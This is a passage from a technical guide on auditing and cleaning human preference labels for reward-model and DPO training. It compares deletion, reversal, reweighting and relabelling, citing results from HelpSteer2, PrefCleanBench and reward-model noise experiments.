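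Each position is right about some labels. Kraus and Kroll sort tasks by how much personal judgement they require, which is a sensible starting point. Disagreement about how often a name appears in a document is almost certainly a mistake, but disagreement about what counts as sexist language often isn't. The positions conflict when a file has one anonymous label per pair and the auditor can't question the annotators. Averaging then risks erasing minority views, while keeping every label could mean training on mistakes. The auditor should record the cause as unknown instead of assuming that either side is right.

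### When to overrule a sincere preference

Some stable preferences are still poor training labels. If an annotator sincerely prefers a confident answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine, a developer should overrule that choice when labelling accuracy, though it may still be useful evidence that people like confident writing. A doctor's opinion should count for more on the dose, but not on whether the answer is too long. The best-informed annotators on a factual question may be a minority. For example, those who have experienced a particular kind of abuse may recognise a threat that others miss.

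A developer's safety rules may forbid a model from explaining how to build a weapon even if most annotators prefer the response that explains it. The developer should record overriding those labels as a policy decision, because calling them errors would make the annotators look careless and inflate the dataset's reported error rate.

Who may overrule an annotator depends on why the developer asked them. Coyne distinguishes three roles, one of which has two versions:

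| Role | What the label should reflect | When the developer may overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developer | The developer's own judgement | Whenever the developer disagrees |
| Evidence about facts | What is true | When better evidence points the other way |
| Evidence about public opinion | What the community thinks | When better evidence about the community points the other way |
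| Authority | The decision of a representative group | Rarely, such as when the answer isn't a reasonable reading of the question |

InstructGPT's developers used annotators as an extension of themselves. They wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and counted it against prospective annotators if their labels agreed with the researchers' less than 75% of the time. Coyne reads Anthropic's approach to HH-RLHF as closer to treating annotators' judgments as evidence, because crowdworkers could interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

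Coyne argues that annotators have authority over a model's values only if they are a random or representative group and the developer agrees to accept their decisions, which requires much more than hiring crowdworkers. A company that removes annotators for disagreeing with its researchers can't claim that the public chose the model's values. Coyne warns that such claims can appear to shift responsibility for harmful outputs away from the company even though it has kept control.

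Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and choosing the annotators' role in each. For example, a developer could ask doctors whether a dose is correct, have staff apply the company's weapons policy, and let a representative panel decide how the model should handle political fiction. An auditor can then judge each label by the right standard. The doctors should mostly agree with one another, but the auditor has no reason to expect the same of the panel.

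Even a representative panel needs a fair way to settle disagreements. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept majority rule if they can hope to win on other issues. The three annotators who like long answers would lose every vote about length, so it would be fairer to let users choose the length.

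## Treating flagged labels and checking the result

An auditor who knows why a label looks wrong can usually decide how to treat it. Many flagged labels are harder to treat because nobody has checked the cause. Developers often delete or reverse all of these at once, which can erase annotators' sincere views or add new errors, and the usual test of a reward model may not show the damage.

### Matching the treatment to the cause

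| Cause | Treatment | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recording fault | Restore the choices from the logs, or reverse the affected batch | A wrong repair spreads as far as the original fault |
| Slip | Ask the annotator again, or collect new labels | $1.50 per pair for three labels at 50 cents each |
| Near-tie | Record a tie, or give the label less weight | The model learns less about small differences |
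| No stable opinion | Give the label less weight, or drop it | Fewer labels on topics people rarely think about |
| Misread instructions | Clarify the question and collect new labels | Old and new labels answer different questions |
| Both responses bad | Drop the pair, or write a better response | Dropping pairs removes many of the hardest prompts |
| Stable split | Keep the proportions, or keep labels by group | Several labels per pair, and annotator identities |
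| Unknown | Keep the label and record the cause as unknown | Some errors stay in the data |

To train on a tie, the developer can count half a label for each response, so that the penalty is smallest when the two scores are equal. Lowering a label's weight to 0.2 reduces its contribution to the penalty to a fifth, but the label still favours one response.

Proportions work the same way for a stable split. If seven annotators prefer the short answer and three prefer the long one, the developer can count 0.7 of a label for the short answer and 0.3 for the long one. This records how large the minority is but not who is in it, so a developer who wants to serve the two groups differently must also record which group each label came from. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends also collecting ratings of single responses, because a choice between two responses doesn't show how good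 the annotator thought each one was.

Representing a small group takes many annotators per pair. If 10% of annotators belong to a group and three random annotators label each pair, 73% of pairs will have no label from that group. Even with 15 annotators, 21% will have none. In simulations, *NUTMEG* (2025), a method for separating careless labels from differences between groups, needed more labels per item to recover the views of smaller groups.

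Dropping every pair with two bad responses can also remove too much data. Chehbouni and colleagues judged 88% of chosen responses in HH-RLHF's harmlessness portion less than acceptable, so this rule would delete most of that portion. Writing good responses for some of these prompts takes more work but keeps the prompts in the training data.

### Whose views deletion removes

NVIDIA's original release of HelpSteer2 shows how filtering can hide disagreement. Wang and colleagues report that three people scored each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Samples had 3.41 annotators on average, so about a fifth must have had five. The released file included only the scores of the three annotators who agreed most. If five people scored a response 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, the file would show three 4s and omit both 1s.

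The vendor also removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and NVIDIA then dropped about 10% of samples, whose remaining scores differed by more than two points. Together, the filters excluded about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.465 in the first labels to 0.706 after clearer guidelines and quality checks, and to 0.791 after the last filter.

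Some of that rise probably reflects better labelling, but selection alone would also raise agreement. Any five coin flips include at least three that match, so keeping the three most similar answers to a two-way question would make random annotators look unanimous. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that differences can come from individual preferences, and chose the two-point limit as a compromise. Zhang and colleagues used a version with individual labels that restores the dropped samples, raising the total from 10,681 pairs to about 12,000.

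Simple thresholds can be ambiguous too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests dropping response pairs with less than 70% agreement between annotators. If three out of four annotators pick the same response, agreement measured as the majority share is 75%, and the pair stays. But if agreement is measured as the share of annotator pairings that agree, it is only 50%, and the pair is dropped. An auditor should state which definition the filter used.

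Removing annotators entirely is also risky. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of ranking annotators by reliability on two datasets with known spammers. In one, 123 people, including 19 spammers, rated the safety of chatbot conversations. The other was an opinion survey of 207 crowdworkers, including 40 spammers. Removing fewer than 5% of annotators worked best. Beyond that, the average ratings moved further from those of the genuine annotators. On the survey, no method separated spammers from genuine annotators more accurately than treating everyone as genuine.

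Most spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's, and the spammers who could be recognised tended to give the same answer every time. Someone who always says "no" often agrees with others on a question where most people answer "no". The closest equivalent in preference data is an annotator who always picks the longer response. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using other evidence as well, such as time spent on each item and test questions with known answers.

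The same label can even be noise in one project and the main interest of another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* also suggests discarding pairs when a reward model disagrees with the label. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) instead trains models for minority groups on the pairs where the group's label disagrees with a general reward model, and discards the pairs where the two match.

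That approach keeps distinctive views but concentrates mistakes. Suppose a group differs from the majority on 15% of pairs, and its annotators mislabel 10% of pairs by accident. A reward model that always predicts the majority view would disagree with 22% of the group's labels. Genuine differences account for 13.5 percentage points and mistakes for 8.5, so 39% of the retained labels would be mistakes. Repeating some of the questions before filtering would show how serious this is.

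### Deleting or reversing

Deleting flagged labels is usually safer than reversing them, because detectors flag many correct labels. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 1,500 of 10,000 pairs. Of the flagged labels, 60% were wrong, compared with 10% of the rest.

| Treatment of the 1,500 flagged pairs | Pairs left | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1,750 | 17.5% |
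| Reverse all | 10,000 | 1,450 | 14.5% |
| Delete all | 8,500 | 850 | 10% |
| Relabel all, with 90% accuracy | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

Reversing the flagged labels makes the file worse if fewer than half of them are wrong. It would give a lower error rate than deletion here only if more than 90% of them were wrong. Careful relabelling reaches the same error rate as deletion without losing any pairs, but costs $2,250 for three labels per pair at 50 cents each.

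Yeh and Li compared treatments on a larger scale in PrefCleanBench, their benchmark of 13 cleaning methods. They cleaned four datasets with each method, trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned dataset by direct preference optimization, and had a separate reward model score its responses. Five detectors came in two versions, one that removed flagged pairs and one that reversed them. Removal gave a higher average score than reversal in 16 of the 20 comparisons. The table shows the four detectors based on reward models or AI judges.

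| Detector and treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority of six reward models: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models: reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six reward models: remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six reward models: reverse | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
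| Reward gap: remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap: reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o: reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Removing the pairs that a majority of reward models voted against gave the highest score on all four datasets. But eight of the 13 methods did worse than no cleaning on HelpSteer2, and ten did worse on UltraFeedback. Reversing labels sometimes scored higher than removing the pairs, as it did on HH-RLHF for pairs that all the reward models voted against.

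Yeh and Li say reversal fails because it repairs only labels that name the wrong response. It can't help when both responses are harmful or when the prompt is too vague to produce a good answer, and it makes any correct flagged label wrong. Removal avoids all three problems, although it also discards the flagged labels that were correct.

The majority-vote method also worked fairly well in other settings. Across eight training algorithms and the same four datasets, it raised the average score in 30 of 32 tests. In one of the two exceptions, which used an algorithm called CPO on HelpSteer2, the score fell sharply, from 6.92 to 4.31. With four other base models, the method raised the score in 11 of 16 tests, and all five declines were on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 had already gone through heavy filtering, so it may have had fewer bad pairs left to remove.

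### How far to trust the benchmark

PrefCleanBench has no verified labels, so it can't show how many of the removed pairs were errors. It measures whether a language model trained on the cleaned data gets better scores, and those scores come from tools much like the ones used for cleaning. If the six reward models and the scoring model all score detailed answers higher, removing pairs where the short answer was labelled as better will raise the language model's score whether or not those labels were wrong.

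Yeh and Li reduced this risk by using a scoring model from outside the committee, and repeated the test with two more. One of those two has the same developer and design as a committee member, but it still scored every cleaned version of UltraFeedback below the original.

GPT-4o also compared responses from models trained on cleaned and original data. The resulting win-or-tie rate counts ties as successes, so two equally good models that tied 30% of the time would each score 65%. A rate of 65% or 70% is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. For the CPO model on HelpSteer2, the rate was 70.5% even though the average reward fell sharply. Human judgments on 50 HH-RLHF prompts agreed well with GPT-4o's, which is the best evidence that the gain on that dataset was real.

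The gain may still have little to do with label errors. One method in the benchmark ignored the labels and kept only the 6,000 most complex prompts, under 4% of HH-RLHF's training pairs. It raised the average reward from 6.00 to 6.72, an increase more than half as large as the one from majority voting. Training on fewer or better prompts can apparently help by itself. The benchmark's results don't include a comparison with random deletion, which is needed to separate that effect from the effect of removing wrong labels.

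### When reversing works

Reversing labels can work after checking them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* started with 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. It then reversed the labels of discarded pairs when people, or AI judges guided by human examples, preferred the rejected response. Adding those pairs raised an eight-billion-parameter reward model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. More data alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because adding 12 million unchecked pairs in an earlier test brought no improvement.

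The gain from relabelling depended very much on how well the labels were checked. AI judges without human examples raised the average score by only 0.1 points. People who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it by 0.4, too little to mean much because three comparable samples had already given results up to 0.6 points apart. People who also had guidelines for each pair, search engines and AI assistants raised it by 3.2 points. Relabelling is therefore worth paying for when annotators have the time and tools to check facts and run code.

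For small trusted sets, a cautious alternative is to reverse a label only if several judges reject it. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) used this rule, with three language models as judges, to prepare sets of 256 and 512 pairs for a competing method. The judges may share biases, so an auditor should still have people read the reversed pairs.

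### Changing the weight of a label

A developer who knows roughly how many labels are wrong can correct for them in training without identifying any. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends this method, robust direct preference optimization, for a file with a known error rate ε:

corrected penalty = ((1 − ε) × penalty for the recorded label − ε × penalty for the opposite label) / (1 − 2ε)

If every label has the same chance ε of being reversed, the corrected penalty equals, on average, the penalty the correct labels would give. When ε is 15%, the corrected penalty is 1.21 times the recorded label's penalty minus 0.21 times the opposite label's penalty.

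Near-ties violate this assumption, as they do for confident learning, and differences in taste violate it more seriously. The correction changes an observed share *p* into (*p* − ε)/(1 − 2ε). If 70% of annotators sincerely prefer the short answer, setting ε to 15% makes the model learn a 79% preference. Setting it to 30% raises that to 100%, which erases the minority's preference.

Other methods estimate a weight for each pair. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested one such method by reversing labels at random and measuring the trained models' win rates against a model trained for two rounds on clean labels. After one round, the weighted method's average win rate across three levels of reversal was 39.3%, against 30.0% for ordinary training. It had a similar advantage when no labels were reversed (48.8% against 37.8%), and ordinary training reached 40.7% on the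 reversed labels after a second round. Much of the benefit may therefore come from faster learning rather than resistance to wrong labels.

Lowering the weights of flagged labels can also suppress a minority's preferences, and this is harder to notice than deletion. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on training image generators, groups mistakes and differences of taste together as "minority preferences" and reduces the influence of both. An auditor should add up the weights for each annotator or group. If a group supplied 30% of the labels but has 12% of the total weight, the method has cut its share of the influence by more than half.

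### Removing labels that cause cycles

Yu and colleagues tested whether training an AI judge on data with fewer cycles makes it more consistent. Their method, ELSPR, started with comparisons by the large model Qwen2.5-Max of responses from 14 language models. Within each group of responses connected by cycles, it ranked the responses by number of wins and treated equal totals as ties. It then deleted every label that didn't fit this ranking, which left about 80% of the data.

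ELSPR deletes more comparisons than necessary to break the cycles. In the earlier example with five responses, reversing or deleting "E beats B" removes both circular triads. ELSPR would also delete "B beats C" and "D beats E", because the two responses in each pair have the same number of wins. Hu and colleagues instead look for the set of comparisons with the smallest total weight whose removal breaks every cycle, which here is only "E beats B".

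Yu and colleagues trained smaller judges on the original and filtered labels, then tested them on responses from seven other language models. The share of responses in inconsistent groups fell from 64.3% to 50.5%. They also trained judges after deleting a random 20% of the labels. On five test sets with the same kind of questions each judge had trained on, their results for this share average 59.9% with all the data, 60.1% after random deletion and 46.7% after filtering. The judges therefore became more consistent because of which labels the method deleted, not because the dataset was smaller.

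Filtering the labels made the judge much more consistent, but its agreement with people barely changed, rising from 66.5% to 67.1%. The test used about 650 questions, so the gain is about four questions. Yu and colleagues don't report agreement with people for random deletion.

### Why held-out accuracy is a poor check

After a repair, developers usually check the new reward model's accuracy on pairs held out from training. Wu's experiment on HH-RLHF showed how little this measure reveals. Wu randomly reversed between 10% and 50% of the 160,800 training labels, trained two kinds of reward model on the results, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unchanged labels. The accuracy figures below are for the smaller model, which had 86 million parameters. The last column, which isn't from the experiment, shows the gap that the Bradley–Terry model should learn for a pair on which 90% of annotators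 agreed before the reversals.

| Labels reversed | Accuracy lost | Expected gap for a 90% preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.20 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 1.52 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 1.05 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 0.66 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 0 |

Random reversals weaken a preference without changing its direction. After 20% of labels are reversed, a 90% preference looks like a 74% preference (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). The model still ranks the same response first, so accuracy barely changes, but the gap between its scores for the two responses more than halves. In Wu's experiment, reversing 16.3% of labels halved the average gap for the smaller model, while the larger, two-billion-parameter model required 32.6%.

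A model's choices can also change considerably while its accuracy stays stable. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model chose a different response than the model trained without the reversals on 11.3% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably have occurred even if the model had been retrained on the same labels.

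A smaller gap can be harmless, because if all gaps shrink in proportion, the reward model still picks the same best response out of 16. Wu therefore had the damaged reward models choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with the undamaged model. The benefit of choosing shrank as more labels were reversed, and disappeared at 50%. Yet every damaged model gave its own selections higher scores as the number of options grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement.

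The effect of label errors depends on which pairs are mislabeled as well as how many. Wu reversed either the 30% of pairs with the largest reward gaps or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the small-gap pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the large-gap pairs left most of it intact. In the smaller model, 40% of choices changed when the small-gap pairs were reversed and 23% when the large-gap pairs were.

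This is surprising, because a wrong label on a clear-cut pair affects the scores more than one on a close pair. One possible explanation is that many other pairs reflect the same obvious preference and outweigh the errors, whereas fewer pairs reflect a fine distinction. The test was also harsher than ordinary carelessness, since it reversed every close pair, while annotators who guessed would get about half of them right. Still, the result is a good reason not to reverse near-ties automatically, especially as detectors are least reliable on them.

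The models were small and HH-RLHF already contained errors, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Errors in the test labels also make measured accuracy less sensitive to real improvements. If 25% of test labels are wrong at random, a repair that raises true accuracy from 80% to 90% raises measured accuracy only from 65% to 70%. Cleaning the test set with the same detector doesn't solve this problem, because accuracy could then rise just from removing the labels that are hard for reward models to predict.

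### Better checks on a repair

The most direct check is to have people read a random sample of the changed labels without knowing which label is new. Suppose the auditor changed 1,500 labels and readers examine 200. They support the new label in 120 cases and the old one in 50, and call 30 ties. The changes then fixed about 900 labels and spoiled about 375, a net gain of 525. For deleted pairs, readers can estimate how many of the labels were wrong. The auditor should also set aside a hand-verified test set, drawn at random before any cleaning.

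Reward gaps on verified pairs are more informative than accuracy alone. After a good repair, the gap should widen on pairs where careful readers agree, but not on pairs that divide annotators. If it widens on both, the repair may have deleted dissenting labels. Because training can also change the overall scale of the scores, the auditor should check that the model is well calibrated on the verified labels. The auditor can also check whether the model has come to rely more on length, as Wu's damaged models did.

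Measuring accuracy separately for each group of annotators can reveal losses that don't show in the average. Suppose accuracy rises by 4 points for the 70% of annotators who like short answers and falls by 8 points for the 30% who like long ones. Overall accuracy still rises by 0.4 points. If the file doesn't identify annotators, the auditor can compare accuracy across types of pair instead, such as those where the chosen response is longer and those where it is shorter.

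Every deletion also needs a control that removes the same number of pairs at random. Suppose a reward model scores 70.0 on a benchmark with all the data, 70.8 after random deletion and 71.5 after targeted deletion. Only 0.7 points of the 1.5-point gain come from choosing the right pairs. The random pairs should come from the same sources as the targeted pairs and have similar lengths. The auditor should train each version several times, because a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs is not evidence that the repair worked.

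Finally, the auditor can test the repair on the task it is meant to improve. For example, the auditor could use each reward model to select the best of 16 responses to each of a few hundred new prompts, then have people compare the selected responses without knowing which model was used. Human comparisons cost more than scoring the responses with another reward model, but they avoid relying on one reward model to evaluate another.

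### What an audit report should record

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Data | Version, number of pairs, sources, and any filtering before release |
| Random sample | How the auditor drew it, how many people read each pair, and the error rate with its margin |
| Detectors | Model, prompt, threshold, number of flags, precision and recall |
| Causes | Number of pairs under each cause, including "unknown" |
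| Treatments | Number of labels corrected, relabelled, reweighted, reversed and deleted, with the rule for each |
| People affected | Share of labels or total weight that each annotator or group lost |
| Policy decisions | Sincere preferences that the developer overruled, and why |
| Checks | Results before and after, by group, with the random-deletion control and the variation between runs |

The auditor should publish the changes as a separate file that lists each pair's original label, new label or weight, cause and evidence. An entry might read, "Chosen response gives 2 PM instead of 10 AM; annotator withdrew the label on a second look; reversed." Someone who disagrees with a decision can then undo it without repeating the audit.

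The report should also list the checks the data didn't allow, such as a search for cycles in HH-RLHF's public file. Otherwise, a reader might assume that the annotators were consistent because no cycles were reported.
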